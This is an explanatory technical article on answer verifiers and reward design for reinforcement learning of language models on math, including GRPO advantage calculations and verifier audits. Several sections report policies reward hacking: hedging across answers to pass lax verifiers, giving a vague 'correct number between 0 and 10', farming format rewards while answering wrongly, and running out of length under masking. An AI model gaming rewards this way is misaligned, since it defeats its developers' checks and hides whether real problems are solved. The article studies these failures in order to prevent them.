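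### How the DAPO verifier handles hedges

The DAPO verifier shows how these choices interact in working code. As *Scorer Choice in Math Reasoning Evaluation* (2026) explains, the prompt that goes with it asks for a last line of the form "Answer:" followed by the answer. The code has no rule against multiple answers, so whether it accepts a hedge depends on punctuation. These results follow from the source code that NVIDIA publishes, again with −2 as the reference:

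| Text after "Answer:" | String after normalisation | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| `2 or -2` | `2or-2` | Reject |
| `x = 2 or x = -2` | `-2` | Accept |
| `$-2$ or $2$` | `-2` | Accept |
| `$2$ or $-2$` | `2` | Reject |

The second hedge passes because the code discards everything before the last equals sign. The third passes because the code keeps only the first expression between dollar signs. Both steps are meant to clean up a single answer, and neither checks whether the discarded text contains a different answer.

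These false positives are less dangerous than they look because each response produces one string that must equal the reference, so a hedge never gets two chances to match. Training might still reinforce a hedge when it passes, but a policy that writes "x = 2 or x = −2" does no better than one that writes "−2".

The normalisation handles lists of roots badly. It strips spaces, then removes the commas if only digits and commas remain. This correctly turns "1,234" into "1234", but it also turns "2, 3" into "23". If the reference is the pair of roots 2 and 3, the verifier accepts the single number 23 and rejects the same roots written as "3, 2", which becomes "32". The code is much better suited to problems with one integer answer than to general mathematics.

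According to a comment in the code, the cut to the last 300 characters is for efficiency, and the longest answer in MATH-500 has 159 characters. The cut also prevents an "Answer:" line in the middle of the reasoning from earning a reward. But it makes the verifier reject a correct response if more than 300 characters of checking follow the answer. XTuner, an open-source training library, uses the same limit when grading GSM8K. Its strict mode requires the number to follow "####", and its flexible mode takes the last number.

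An optional setting in the DAPO verifier, called strict box, replaces the "Answer:" rule. It takes the last box in the final 100 characters of the response and compares its contents with the reference without any normalisation. An extra space inside the box causes a rejection, and the 159-character answer could never pass because it is longer than the text the verifier reads. But the setting does not require a single box, so a response that ends with `\boxed{2}` followed by `\boxed{-2}` passes when the reference is −2. Developers who want a single-answer rule have to add one.

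The prompt must also require the same format that the verifier checks for. *Scorer Choice in Math Reasoning Evaluation* found that Qwen3 models often boxed their answers and omitted the "Answer:" line the prompt required, so the DAPO rule rejected most of their responses whether or not the answers were correct.

### Testing the rules before training

Developers can look for such errors by fuzzing the verifier, which means generating many awkward responses and checking how it handles them. Ray (2026), in *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, fuzzed verifiers for mathematics, tool calls and code. For the mathematics test, Ray generated responses to simple arithmetic problems, with variations such as contradictory answers, missing markers, partial answers and approximate decimals, and labelled each response as correct or incorrect by design.

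Each test set contained 120 incorrect and 80 correct responses. Ray started with a deliberately faulty verifier that took the first number in the response, then added one rule at a time:

| Rule added | Wrong responses accepted, out of 120 |
|---|---|
| None (takes the first number anywhere) | 100 |
| Require a final-answer marker | 28 |
| Reject contradictory final answers | 28 |
| Parse numbers with a tight tolerance | 0 |

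The required marker removed 72 of the 100 false positives, and tighter number parsing removed the other 28. The contradiction check removed none, but such checks may still be useful. The marker rule had presumably already caught the contradictory responses in the test set, and the remaining 28 were probably near misses, such as a slightly wrong decimal, which contain no contradiction to detect. The contradiction check might have removed some false positives if the rules had been applied in a different order, or if more responses had contained two marked answers.

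Ray also ran 100 of the mathematics cases through two verifiers built on existing software, Math-Verify and a stricter checker that required a marked final answer and used SymPy, a Python library for symbolic mathematics. Coverage is the share of responses the verifier could parse.

| Verifier | Wrong responses accepted | Correct responses rejected | All responses accepted | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
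| Math-Verify | 10 of 60 | 0 of 40 | 50 of 100 | 90% |
| SymPy checker | 0 of 60 | 0 of 40 | 40 of 100 | 76% |

All ten of Math-Verify's false positives were "partial answer" cases, in which the correct value appeared in prose without the marker that Ray's format requires. Ray describes them as a mismatch between what Math-Verify accepts and what the format allows. A developer who wanted to accept unmarked answers might count some of them as correct.

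Ray presents the lower acceptance and coverage as a drawback of strictness. In this test, however, the SymPy checker accepted all 40 correct responses, so the drop in acceptance from 50 to 40 comes entirely from rejecting the ten false positives. The 24 responses it couldn't parse should all have been rejected anyway. The comparison is a good reason to report acceptance and coverage along with false positives, since a verifier that can't parse anything would also have a false-positive rate of zero. But the test doesn't show how many correct responses strict rules would reject when answers are harder to parse, because both verifiers could easily parse the correct responses here.

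Ray then tested whether feedback from the reward was enough to find the errors. A random search through a fixed collection of response templates found an exploit in the faulty mathematics verifier within two attempts in 94 of 100 trials, and within four attempts in all of them. A simple learning algorithm that adjusted the probability of each template reached an average reward of 0.97, but the strict verifier accepted only 17% of its responses. When Ray trained the same algorithm with the strict verifier, reward and measured correctness necessarily matched, because the strict verifier supplied both.

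The study is a small demonstration. Ray inserted the faults deliberately, wrote the templates and did not train a language model. Even if the 120 wrong responses had been a random sample, finding no false positives among them would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 2.5%. They were not, and a policy under training may produce responses that no template anticipated. Fuzzing can therefore show that a verifier has a hole, but a clean result is weak evidence that there are no holes outside the test's coverage. It is still worth doing because it runs in ordinary Python and needs no GPU.

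### What gets past every format rule

A response that contains only `\boxed{-2}` satisfies the strictest format rule, whether the policy calculated the logarithm or guessed. Accepting a correct guess isn't a false positive, but it rewards the policy for something other than solving the problem. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) points out that a reward based on the final answer can't distinguish a derived answer from one found by search. It conjectures that this is why models learn to guess and check when they can't derive an answer, but doesn't test this with a training experiment.

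Random guesses succeed less often on problems with many possible answers, so these problems offer some protection that format rules cannot provide. Across eight rollouts, at least one random guess is correct about 90% of the time when there are four options, but about 0.8% of the time when the answer is an integer from 0 to 999.

A policy can also hedge within a single answer. *GLM-4.5V and GLM-4.1V-Thinking* (2025), a paper on two models that work with images and text, reports that after more than 500 training iterations a policy answered a counting problem with "a correct number between 0 and 10". Some model-based verifiers accepted this. The response gives one answer in one place, so it would pass a rule that counts markers. A numeric comparison would reject it because it isn't a number, which is a good reason to require a specific type of answer wherever the problem allows.

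Format rules also don't fix errors in the equivalence check. The DAPO verifier deletes both "dollars" and "cents", so it treats "50 dollars" and "50 cents" as the same answer. The numeric check in ModelScope's *Source code for trinity.utils.math_eval_utils* also accepts the reference multiplied or divided by 100, to allow for percentages. If the reference is 5, a response with the single boxed answer 500 passes. CWM accepts an answer if either of its two equivalence checkers does, which reduces false negatives but lets a false positive from either checker earn a reward.

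Preventing some of these errors requires rules about the mathematics. When a problem asks the policy to solve an inequality, the policy can copy the inequality from the question, and the copy is equivalent to the solution. Math-Verify therefore rejects an inequality by default when the reference is an interval, even if the two describe the same numbers. According to the documentation on Ecosyste.ms, this rule is meant to stop models from earning rewards by repeating the question. It also denies the reward to a policy that solves the problem but writes 1 < x < 2 instead of (1, 2).

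## What reward should missing, malformed and multiple answers receive?

The developer can score a response with no readable answer, or with two conflicting ones, the same as an ordinary wrong answer or lower. The lower score may be less safe than it looks. GRPO computes each rollout's advantage relative to its group, so lowering the score of malformed responses can raise the advantage of wrong answers in the right format.

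### The schemes in use

The simplest scheme gives 1 to a correct answer in the required place and 0 to everything else. *Open-Reasoner-Zero* (2025), a recipe for training base models directly, uses it, and so does *How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?* (2026). Both extract the text between answer tags and compare it with the reference. Neither has a separate format reward, but a correct answer outside the tags still gets 0 because it can't match.

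*What Broke & Why* (2026), a collection of practical lessons on reinforcement learning, arrived at nearly the same scheme after a model learned to collect format rewards while getting the problems wrong. The fix was to multiply the correctness reward by the format reward instead of adding the two. *Aryabhata 2* also multiplies them. Its format score depends partly on the length of the final explanation, so correct answers can earn different amounts, but wrong answers always earn 0.

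*DAPO* (2025), the recipe behind the DAPO verifier, gives 1 to correct answers and −1 to all others. Other recipes add a format bonus. *Ring-Zero* (2026) and *Language as a Latent Variable for Reasoning Optimization* (2026) both add 1 for the required structure, while PyTorch's *Source code for torchrl.envs.llm.reward.math* adds 0.1 by default. *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* (2026) also adds 0.1 for countdown, a puzzle about combining given numbers to reach a target, but gives 1 or 0 with no bonus for ordinary mathematics problems.

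| Recipe | Date | Correct, right format | Wrong, right format | Wrong, broken format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Open-Reasoner-Zero* | March 2025 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| *DAPO* | March 2025 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* (countdown) | January 2026 | 1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| *Language as a Latent Variable for Reasoning Optimization* | April 2026 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| *Aryabhata 2* | May 2026 | Format score | 0 | 0 |
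| *Ring-Zero* | July 2026 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| PyTorch | Undated | 1 | 0.1 | 0 |

A format bonus can let a wrong answer score as high as a correct one, or higher. In *Language as a Latent Variable for Reasoning Optimization*, a correct answer without the required reasoning section scores 1, the same as a wrong answer with perfect formatting. *Structure Over Scale* (2026) caps its format bonus at 0.75, below the 1.0 for a correct answer, to prevent reward hacking. But it also subtracts 0.3 for missing or unclosed tags, so a correct answer with broken tags and no bonus would score 0.7, less than a wrong answer with the full bonus.

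A third group of recipes sets explicit penalties. *Pushing the Boundaries of Natural Reasoning* (2026) gives a moderate negative reward when there is no extractable answer or a closing tag is missing, and a harsher one for repetition loops and timeouts. *Revealing Behavioral Plasticity in Large Language Models* subtracts an amount between 0 and 1 from any response with the wrong format, so a correct answer keeps some reward, while a wrong one that would have scored 0 gets a negative reward. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) subtracts 0.5 if the response doesn't end with a box but floors the total at 0, so the penalty can only cancel partial credit.

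### Why only a third value changes the update

The choice between 1/0 and 1/−1 makes no difference to standard GRPO. Multiplying every reward in a group by a positive number a and adding b turns the mean into a × mean + b and the standard deviation into a × standard deviation. The advantage stays the same:

(a × reward + b − a × mean − b) / (a × standard deviation) = (reward − mean) / standard deviation

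The 1/−1 scheme is the 1/0 scheme with a = 2 and b = −1. By the same argument, the 2, 1 and 0 in the table are equivalent to 1, 0 and −1. A full-point bonus for good format is therefore equivalent to a full-point penalty for bad format.

Scoring malformed responses differently from ordinary wrong answers changes the advantage that the wrong answers receive. Suppose a group of eight rollouts has two correct answers, four wrong answers and two malformed responses. If all six failures score 0, the mean is 0.25, the standard deviation is 0.433, and each wrong answer gets an advantage of −0.58. If the malformed responses score −1 instead, the mean is 0 and the standard deviation is 0.707. Each wrong answer's score then equals the mean, so its advantage is 0.

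A second group has six wrong answers, two malformed responses and no correct answers. If every failure scores 0, the group contributes nothing to the update. If only the malformed responses score −1, the mean reward is −0.25 and each wrong answer gets an advantage of +0.58, so training reinforces the six wrong answers because they are correctly formatted.

| Group | Rewards for correct, wrong, malformed | Advantage of correct | Advantage of wrong | Advantage of malformed |
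|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 correct, 4 wrong, 2 malformed | 1, 0, 0 | +1.73 | −0.58 | −0.58 |
| | 1, 0, −1 | +1.41 | 0 | −1.41 |
| | 1, 0.1, 0 | +1.72 | −0.49 | −0.74 |
| 6 wrong, 2 malformed | 1, 0, 0 | None in group | 0 | 0 |
| | 1, 0, −1 | None in group | +0.58 | −1.73 |
| | 1, 0.1, 0 | None in group | +0.58 | −1.73 |

The rows with a 0.1 bonus show that making the bonus small limits its effect only when the group contains correct answers. When the group contains none, dividing by the standard deviation undoes the reduction, so a difference of 0.001 would have the same effect as a difference of 1. In general, if a malformed response scores −λ and a wrong answer 0, wrong answers get a positive advantage whenever λ times the number of malformed responses exceeds the number of correct ones.

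Giving malformed answers a third reward value, separate from those for correct and wrong answers, can affect a large share of training on hard problems. Suppose 5% of responses are correct and 10% are malformed. About 34% of groups of eight then contain a correct answer, while about 39% contain no correct answer but at least one malformed response. With the third value, more groups would train the policy only on format than would train it on correctness at all. If the malformed share falls to 1%, these format-only groups shrink to about 5%, so the problem mostly affects early training, provided the policy learns the format.

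*DAPO* would remove such groups, because it discards any group in which none or all of the responses are correct and samples new ones until the batch is full. Gupta and Joshi describe this as filtering out groups whose responses all share one reward, which is equivalent when there are only two reward values but not when there are three. The group of six wrong and two malformed responses contains two different rewards, so a filter based on equal rewards would keep it, while a filter that counts correct answers would drop it. Even the stricter filter keeps groups with, say, one correct answer, four wrong ones and three malformed ones, where a −1 penalty for malformed answers gives each wrong answer an advantage of +0.38.

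Another option is Dr. GRPO, which, as Gupta and Joshi note, drops the division by the standard deviation. A 0.1 bonus then stays small, but in the group with no correct answers, each wrong answer would still get +0.025, which has the wrong sign. Multiplication avoids the problem because every wrong answer earns 0 whatever its format. A developer can still give partial credit to correct answers with minor format errors by multiplying by 0.5, for example, instead of 0.

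### When hedging pays

The argument for a third value is stronger for hedges, because detection may be imperfect. Let p be the probability that a single committed answer is right, h the probability that a hedge contains the right answer, and d the probability that the verifier detects the hedge. A right answer scores 1, a wrong one 0 and a detected hedge s. Assume the worst case for undetected hedges, in which the verifier accepts any hedge that contains the right answer. The average rewards are then

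committing: p

hedging: (1 − d) × h + d × s

Hedging earns more when

d < (h − p) / (h − s)

Suppose a single answer is right with probability 0.30 and a hedge contains the right answer with probability 0.60. If detected hedges score 0, hedging has a higher expected reward than a single answer when the verifier detects less than 50% of hedges (0.30/0.60). If they score −1, that threshold falls to about 19% (0.30/1.60).

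| Single answer right | Hedge contains right answer | Break-even detection, s = 0 | s = −0.5 | s = −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.95 | 16% | 10% | 8% |
| 0.30 | 0.60 | 50% | 27% | 19% |
| 0.10 | 0.30 | 67% | 25% | 15% |
| 0.05 | 0.50 | 90% | 45% | 30% |

The last row is for a list of ten equally plausible guesses. With s = 0 the threshold is 1 − p/h, so listing k such guesses earns more reward on average than giving one answer unless the verifier catches at least 1 − 1/k of these lists. A penalty helps most here, where guessing puts little reward at risk.

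These figures assume that an ordinary wrong answer scores 0. If correct answers score 1 and wrong answers score −1, a detected hedge that scores −1 is treated the same as a wrong answer, and the threshold for the 0.30 and 0.60 example goes back to 50%. Lowering it to 19% would require scoring detected hedges at −3.

False alarms weaken the case for a penalty. If the verifier mistakes a fraction f of single answers for hedges, committing earns (1 − f) × p + f × s, and the condition becomes

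d < (h − p + f × (p − s)) / (h − s)

With f at 10%, the threshold rises from 50% to 55% when s is 0, and from 19% to 27% when s is −1. The penalty still makes hedging less attractive, but it lowers the average reward for committing from 0.27 to 0.17. A response that corrects itself could easily be flagged by mistake, so a developer should measure f before setting s below 0.

The larger weakness is that hand-written rules miss hedges systematically rather than at random. A rule might catch every hedge that uses two boxes and miss every hedge written inside one box. Its average detection rate could be 90% at the start of training, well above every threshold in the table when detected hedges score −1. But for hedges inside one box, d is 0, so hedging increases expected reward however large the penalty is, because the policy never receives it. Training can then shift the policy to that form.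 A penalty is useful against errors that are close to random, such as those of an inconsistent model-based detector. For a rule with a known gap, closing the gap or checking only a single committed value matters more.

The penalty also has the side effect shown in the previous tables. In a group of six wrong single answers and two detected hedges, scoring the hedges −1 reinforces the six wrong answers. A developer might accept this for a while to teach the policy to commit to one answer, but that is a poor reason to keep the penalty once hedges are rare.

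### What training runs show about format rewards

Strict format penalties can prevent a weak base model from learning at all. In *SimpleRL-Zoo*, Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained ten base models on about 8,000 problems from GSM8K and the competition set MATH. A correct answer received 1 and a wrong one 0, with no format reward. All ten models improved, with average accuracy over several benchmarks rising from 10.6% to 22.0% for Llama-3.1-8B and from 40.3% to 55.2% for Qwen-2.5-7B.

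Zeng and colleagues then gave −1 to any response that broke the format, for example by leaving the answer unboxed. Llama's responses quickly became longer, its accuracy did not improve, and training eventually collapsed. Qwen, which followed the format from the start, did well at first but later lost accuracy and wrote much shorter reasoning. They conclude that the penalty discourages correct exploration by models that have not yet learned the format.

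That explanation fits Llama, whose correct but unboxed answers would score below boxed wrong ones. It is less convincing for Qwen, which rarely broke the format at the start, and the reason for Qwen's late decline remains unclear. The strict version both denied credit to unboxed correct answers and gave them a negative reward, so the experiment doesn't show how much harm denying credit alone would have done.

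*Open-Reasoner-Zero* suggests that it can be enough to give 1 for a correct answer in the required place and 0 for everything else. With a suitable prompt, its base model already produced well-formatted responses with high probability, and the 1/0 reward quickly reinforced the format. In preliminary experiments, more complicated rewards were unnecessary and a possible source of reward hacking. This result depends on the base model often following the format before training. If a policy almost never puts a correct answer in the required place, nearly every reward is 0 and the policy learns little about mathematics or format. A simpler prompt, more lenient extraction at first or some fine-tuning on formatted examples would give training some rewarded answers to reinforce.

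In *Ring-Zero*, the looser rule did harm. The paper compared two rules on a model with 104 billion parameters. The loose rule required only a reasoning section, while the strict rule also required a tagged answer and an immediate stop after it. Under the loose rule, responses grew rapidly while the reward stagnated, because the model kept adding garbled text after the answer. Under the strict rule the model stopped properly, and the recipe uses the strict rule in all its training stages. These results can be consistent with those of Zeng and colleagues, because a requirement to stop prevents a specific bad behavior, while a −1 for unboxed answers also penalizes correct work. However, *Ring-Zero* tested the two rules on only one model, which was much larger than Llama-3.1-8B.

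Much of an apparent improvement may have nothing to do with checking answers. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B a reward of 1 for any response with at least one non-empty box, whether or not the answer was right. Its MATH-500 score rose by 13.8 points, compared with 29.1 points when the reward depended on the true answers. On AIME 2024, a competition benchmark, the gains were 10.3 and 15.3 points.

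Gains from format rewards do not show that these rewards teach mathematics. Each of the weak or misleading rewards that Shao and colleagues tested failed to produce similar gains on at least one other model, and Llama and OLMo models often did not improve or got worse. On AIME 2025, whose problems were newer than the models' training data, rewards that ignored the true answers changed Qwen's score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points. Some of the MATH-500 gain may come from strengthening the model's existing habits. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B was right 60.9% of the time when it reasoned in Python-like code and 28.0% when it did not, and training on the misleading rewards made such code more common.

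Memorized test problems may also inflate these results. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reconstruct 54.6% of MATH-500 problems from the first 60% of each, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. A developer testing a format bonus should therefore include a run that rewards format alone, preferably on more than one model family and on recent problems. Otherwise, the developer can't tell whether the correctness reward caused a higher score.

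Adding further reward terms for length or style brings more risk. *Shaping Reasoning Through Rewards*, a bachelor's thesis by Pradipta, trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on 1,000 GSM8K problems under three reward schemes, with five runs each. The simplest scheme, which gave 80% of the weight to accuracy and 20% to format, reached 48.4% on the test set. The other two added terms for length and repetition, and one of them also rewarded phrases such as "Step 1:". They reached only 22.8% and 29.9%. In all three schemes, breaking the format reduced the whole reward to 0.

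Pradipta blames conflicting objectives and reward hacking. GRPO's normalisation offers a more specific explanation. The length term gave a wrong answer −0.9 if it was very short and −0.1 if it reached 500 tokens. With a 10% weight, the difference came to 0.08. In a group with no correct answers, GRPO would scale up this difference and reinforce the longest wrong answers. Under the simple scheme, well-formatted wrong answers would all receive the same reward.

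Even the best of the three schemes may have produced a weak model, judging by its absolute score. Zeng and colleagues measured 55.7% on GSM8K for the same base model before any training, although they used a different prompt and decoding method. The thesis is therefore better evidence against the extra terms than for the 20% format bonus.

Developers sometimes have to patch the format reward as well. *Language as a Latent Variable for Reasoning Optimization* requires at least 100 characters of reasoning, because otherwise the policy could earn the format point with almost none. Filler can also meet this requirement, so it makes the shortcut harder but doesn't rule it out. The code from PyTorch is looser and gives the 0.1 bonus for any non-empty text between answer tags, even a question mark.

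### Responses that run out of space

Responses can also lack an answer because they reached the length limit. Treating them as wrong pushes the policy toward shorter responses. *PAEC* (2026) used a limit of 3,072 tokens and reports that about a tenth of responses were cut off at the start of training, and fewer later as the policy adapted. But some of the unfinished responses might have reached the right answer with more tokens, and penalizing those is a false negative caused by the limit.

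*DAPO* calls this reward noise. It first masked truncated responses, excluding them from the update, which raised the AIME 2024 score from 30% to 36%. It later added a length penalty that grows linearly from 0 at 16,384 tokens to −1 at the hard limit of 20,480. Adding this penalty to a recipe that already included masking and one other change raised the score from 38% to 41%. *DAPO* added its techniques one after another, so these figures don't show what each would contribute alone. *Surrogate Signals from Format and Length* (2025), which trains without reference answers, also penalises excess length before the context limit to prevent truncation.

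With the gradual penalty, it does matter whether correct and wrong answers receive 1 and 0 or 1 and −1, because the penalty doesn't scale with the correctness reward. With 1 and −1, a correct answer that finishes right at the limit scores 0, which is still above the −1 for a short wrong answer. With 1 and 0, both answers would score 0.

Later experiments found that masking helps more when the token limit is low. *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* (2025) compared masking with a negative reward at four stages of training a 7-billion-parameter model. At a limit of 8,000 tokens, which about 30% of responses initially exceeded, masking clearly helped. It helped less at 16,000 tokens and made almost no difference at 24,000. At 32,000 it was slightly worse, scoring 70.2% on AIME 2024 compared with 71.4% for the negative reward, which also led to more concise responses. This gap is small, since each score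 has a standard deviation of about 0.7 points, but masking also scored lower on AIME 2025 and two coding benchmarks. *Part I* (2025), a comparison of reinforcement learning techniques for reasoning, similarly found that masking helped substantially at 8,000 tokens and tended to produce longer responses at 20,000.

Masking also creates a loophole, because a policy that never finishes never receives a negative advantage. Consider a group with two correct answers, four wrong ones and two truncated responses. If truncated responses score 0, they and the wrong answers all get −0.58. The *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) tested two kinds of masking that would change this:

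| Treatment of truncated responses | Correct | Wrong | Truncated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score 0, no mask | +1.73 | −0.58 | −0.58 |
| Include in group mean, then mask | +1.73 | −0.58 | 0 |
| Exclude from group mean and mask | +1.41 | −0.71 | 0 |

With either mask, the policy does better by running out of space than by answering wrongly, and this incentive is stronger when the group mean excludes truncated responses. Consistent with this, excluding truncated responses from the mean raised accuracy among finished responses, but the share of truncated responses also rose steadily and overall accuracy fell, which the report calls apparent reward hacking. Including truncated responses in the mean gave intermediate results. Neither mask improved accuracy when the researchers later tested the models with a 32,000-token limit.

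Leaving truncated responses unmasked also creates a distortion, because training accuracy can rise while the finished answers get worse. Training accuracy equals the share of responses that finish multiplied by the accuracy of those that do. If the share that finish rises from 60% to 90% while their accuracy falls from 50% to 40%, training accuracy rises from 30% to 36%. *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* describes this pattern in the first 100 steps of a run that began with about 40% of responses truncated. Accuracy among finished responses then began to recover. By the end of that stage, average length had fallen from about 12,500 to 5,400 tokens with little change in accuracy at a 32,000-token limit, and the recipe left masking out.

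Masking truncated responses makes most sense early in training, when a short limit cuts off a lot of potentially good work. Developers who use it should track the share of truncated responses, stop masking if that share rises, and read some of the truncated text. Zeng and colleagues found that one small Mistral model's truncated responses were incoherent text in mixed languages, which developers should not shield from a penalty. They also shouldn't mask a response that stops normally without giving an answer, because the length limit didn't cut it off.

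## How many correct answers do strict rules reject?

Published estimates of how many correct answers rules reject vary widely. The rule-based verifiers that Huang and colleagues tested rejected 14% of correct answers on average. *TinyV* (2025) is a small model that rechecks rejected responses. Gupta and Joshi report that 38.5% of the rejected responses in the data behind it were correct. That figure is a share of rejected responses rather than of correct answers, so it is not directly comparable with the 14%. Estimates of the same quantity also differ, because small changes to a verifier's settings can reverse many of its verdicts.

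### An audit of four configurations

Counting false negatives normally requires someone to decide which rejected answers were correct. Xin avoided this in *Where the Verifier Fails* by rewriting 4,990 reference answers in ways that cannot change their value, such as adding a period or replacing `\frac{1}{2}` with `\dfrac{1}{2}`. The rewritten answers are certainly correct, so any rejection is a false negative. Similarly, adding one to a reference answer makes it certainly wrong, so accepting it is a false positive. The audit used 43 rewriting rules and four verifier configurations, and it produced 307,420 verdicts.

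The construction guarantees that two expressions have the same value, but not that a model would ever write the second one. Xin also scored each verifier only on the forms within its intended scope, so rejecting a boxed answer didn't lower the score of a string comparison with no extraction step.

| Configuration | Rewrites accepted | Rewrites that got a verdict | Accepted among those |
|---|---|---|---|
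| String normaliser from the DeepSeekMath line | 95.2% | 100% | 95.2% |
| Cascade of string, numeric and SymPy checks | 87.3% | 87.3% | 100% |
| Math-Verify, LaTeX extraction (default) | 79.9% | 100% | 79.9% |
| Math-Verify, plain expressions only | 53.8% | 100% | 53.8% |

The cascade never rejected a correct answer that it could parse. All of its failures were crashes, and more than half of them involved unreduced fractions. A training program usually turns a crash into a reward of 0, so it affects the policy the same way a rejection does. But to fix a crash, the developer needs to change the parser rather than the comparison.

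Whitespace and punctuation caused 93.0% of the failures in the default Math-Verify configuration. It accepted `\frac{1}{2}` but rejected the same fraction followed by a period or a line break. The share is this high partly because half of Xin's rewrites for that configuration changed whitespace or punctuation. Math-Verify rejected 37.2% of those and only about 3% of the rest, although the rate for sets was 37.5%. These failures probably affect training less than the figures suggest, because when a verifier reads the contents of a box, the period at the end of the sentence is rarely included.

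Two thousand of the reference answers were synthetic, because sets and intervals were too rare in the existing datasets. Without the synthetic answers, the acceptance rates were 87.8% for the string normaliser, 88.3% for the cascade, 84.1% for default Math-Verify and 57.5% for the plain-expression setting. Excluding them swaps the top two and shrinks the gap between best and worst from 41 percentage points to 31, although Xin describes the ordering as preserved.

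### Why the configuration matters

The two Math-Verify configurations differ only in the kind of expression they look for, yet they disagreed on 49.9% of the 31,266 rewrites. About a quarter of those rewrites were outside the intended scope of the plain-expression setting, so the figure overstates how much the two would disagree in proper use, but a developer who loaded the wrong setting would still train on its verdicts. The disagreement was most extreme for scientific notation, where the default accepted all 326 examples and the plain-expression setting accepted none. A paper that only names Math-Verify as its verifier therefore leaves the false-negative rate largely undetermined, and Xin recommends that researchers also report the version and extraction settings.

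On real responses, the choice of comparison rule can matter much less. In *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?*, Xin (2026) scored about 200,000 responses from Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct under four rules. The strictest required an exact string match and accepted 24.7% of responses. The most flexible, which allowed for fractions, percentages and the order of sets, accepted 26.3%. If all the extra answers were correct, exact matching lost about 6% of the rewards. Switching between any two of the rules changed the sign of an advantage in at most 0.83% of groups. But all four rules used the same extraction step, so the comparison leaves out mistakes in finding the answer. The responses were also an easy case, since they came from a small model that mostly writes simple boxed answers.

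The audit also confirmed that a relative tolerance of one part in 10,000 causes the off-by-one errors mentioned earlier. The cascade, which uses this tolerance, rejected all 1,081 off-by-one answers for references below 10,000 and accepted all 206 at or above that size. The other three configurations accepted none. The cascade's overall false-positive rate on this test, 16.0%, is a poor guide to its rate in training, because it depends on how many large numbers the dataset contains. The accepted range also widens as the reference grows, so for a reference of 5,000,000, any answer within 500 passes.

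### What a rejected correct answer does to training

Suppose four of eight rollouts are correct and the verifier rejects one of them. The mean reward is 0.375, so the three accepted rollouts get an advantage of +1.29 and the rejected one gets −0.77, the same as the four wrong answers. With an accurate verifier, the rejected rollout would have had an advantage of +1, but the update instead makes this correct rollout less likely.

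On harder problems, a group of sampled answers often contributes nothing to training because the verifier accepts none of them. If the policy solves a problem 10% of the time, 57% of groups of eight contain a correct answer. The share containing an accepted answer falls to 49% if the verifier rejects 20% of correct answers, and to 34% if it rejects 50%. These rejections slow learning and may also lower the final score. Gupta and Joshi report an experiment in which a rule-based verifier's ordinary false negatives slowed early training and left the final score 2.6 points below that of a run that corrected them.

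A policy can often avoid these rejections by changing how it formats its answers. Gupta and Joshi cite policies that learned to box their answers because Math-Verify rewarded it. As more responses use the accepted format, the false-negative rate falls without any change to the verifier.

Training longer doesn't help when the verifier can't read any correct answer to a problem, for example because it crashes on every answer that is an interval. Incomplete references have a similar effect on a policy that always finds one of the valid answers they omit. Zhu and Kang used GPT-5 Pro to list every valid answer to the problems they rechecked and found that 9.0% had incomplete references, which better parsing would not have fixed.

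False negatives may also make reasoning longer. Li, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *MiroMind-M1*, argue that a policy that loses reward for correct answers learns to revise valid solutions and add unnecessary steps. They modified Math-Verify to handle units, percentages, constants such as π and small differences in precision, using a cascade of checks. Their 32-billion-parameter model then gave considerably shorter correct answers on AIME than Skywork-OR1-32B-Preview. Its accuracy was similar on AIME 2024 (77.5% vs. 77.1%) and lower on AIME 2025 (65.6% vs. 68.2%).

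The explanation is plausible, but the comparison is weak evidence for it. Skywork's model came from another team and had different training data, and Li and colleagues also credit a repetition penalty and a gradually increasing length limit for the shorter responses. A better test would be to train the same model with the old and new verifiers and compare response lengths. Li and colleagues also don't report how many wrong answers the more permissive verifier accepts.

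### Do errors cluster within a group?

If a verifier's mistakes were independent, an unlucky rejection would usually affect only one or two rollouts in a group. Xin's study of GRPO groups tested this on 24,998 groups of eight. It used the intraclass correlation, which is 0 when errors in the same group are no more alike than errors in different groups and 1 when all the rollouts in a group share the same outcome. The estimate was 0.530. A standard formula from survey sampling converts this into an effective number of independent observations:

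8 / (1 + 7 × 0.530) = 1.70

The correlation was close to 0 for answers with units and 0.09 for answers with trailing whitespace, but 0.47 for fractions and 0.69 for square roots. The higher correlations make sense if the problem determines the difficult part of the answer. For some problems, every correct answer contains a root, while a stray line break may appear in one rollout and not the next.

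Differences in problem difficulty could produce much of the same pattern, as Xin acknowledges, because pooling easy and hard problems creates a correlation even if the errors are independent within each problem. Xin also calculated the correlation from the rules' verdicts rather than from human judgments of which answers were correct. The same limitation affects the study's finding that about 65% of groups received identical rewards, compared with about 9% if every problem were equally hard. The 1.70 figure therefore doesn't measure how much shared formatting harms training. The practical concern remains, because larger groups can't average out an error that affects every rollout.

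### Correcting the update for known error rates

In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025) keep the faulty verifier and adjust the training update to account for its errors. They model the verifier as a noisy channel with a fixed false-positive rate (FPR) and false-negative rate (FNR), and derive two corrections.

The backward correction changes the reward so that its average equals the true reward:

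corrected reward = (reward − FPR) / (1 − FPR − FNR)

With an FPR of 5% and an FNR of 20%, the denominator J is 0.75. An accepted response gets a reward of 1.27 and a rejected one gets −0.07. Correct answers pass 80% of the time, so their rewards average 1, and wrong answers pass 5% of the time, so theirs average 0. The developer has to know both rates, and dividing by a small J magnifies the noise. Because the formula only shifts and rescales the rewards, GRPO's normalisation would undo it, and Gupta and Joshi note that the correction therefore has to come after that step.

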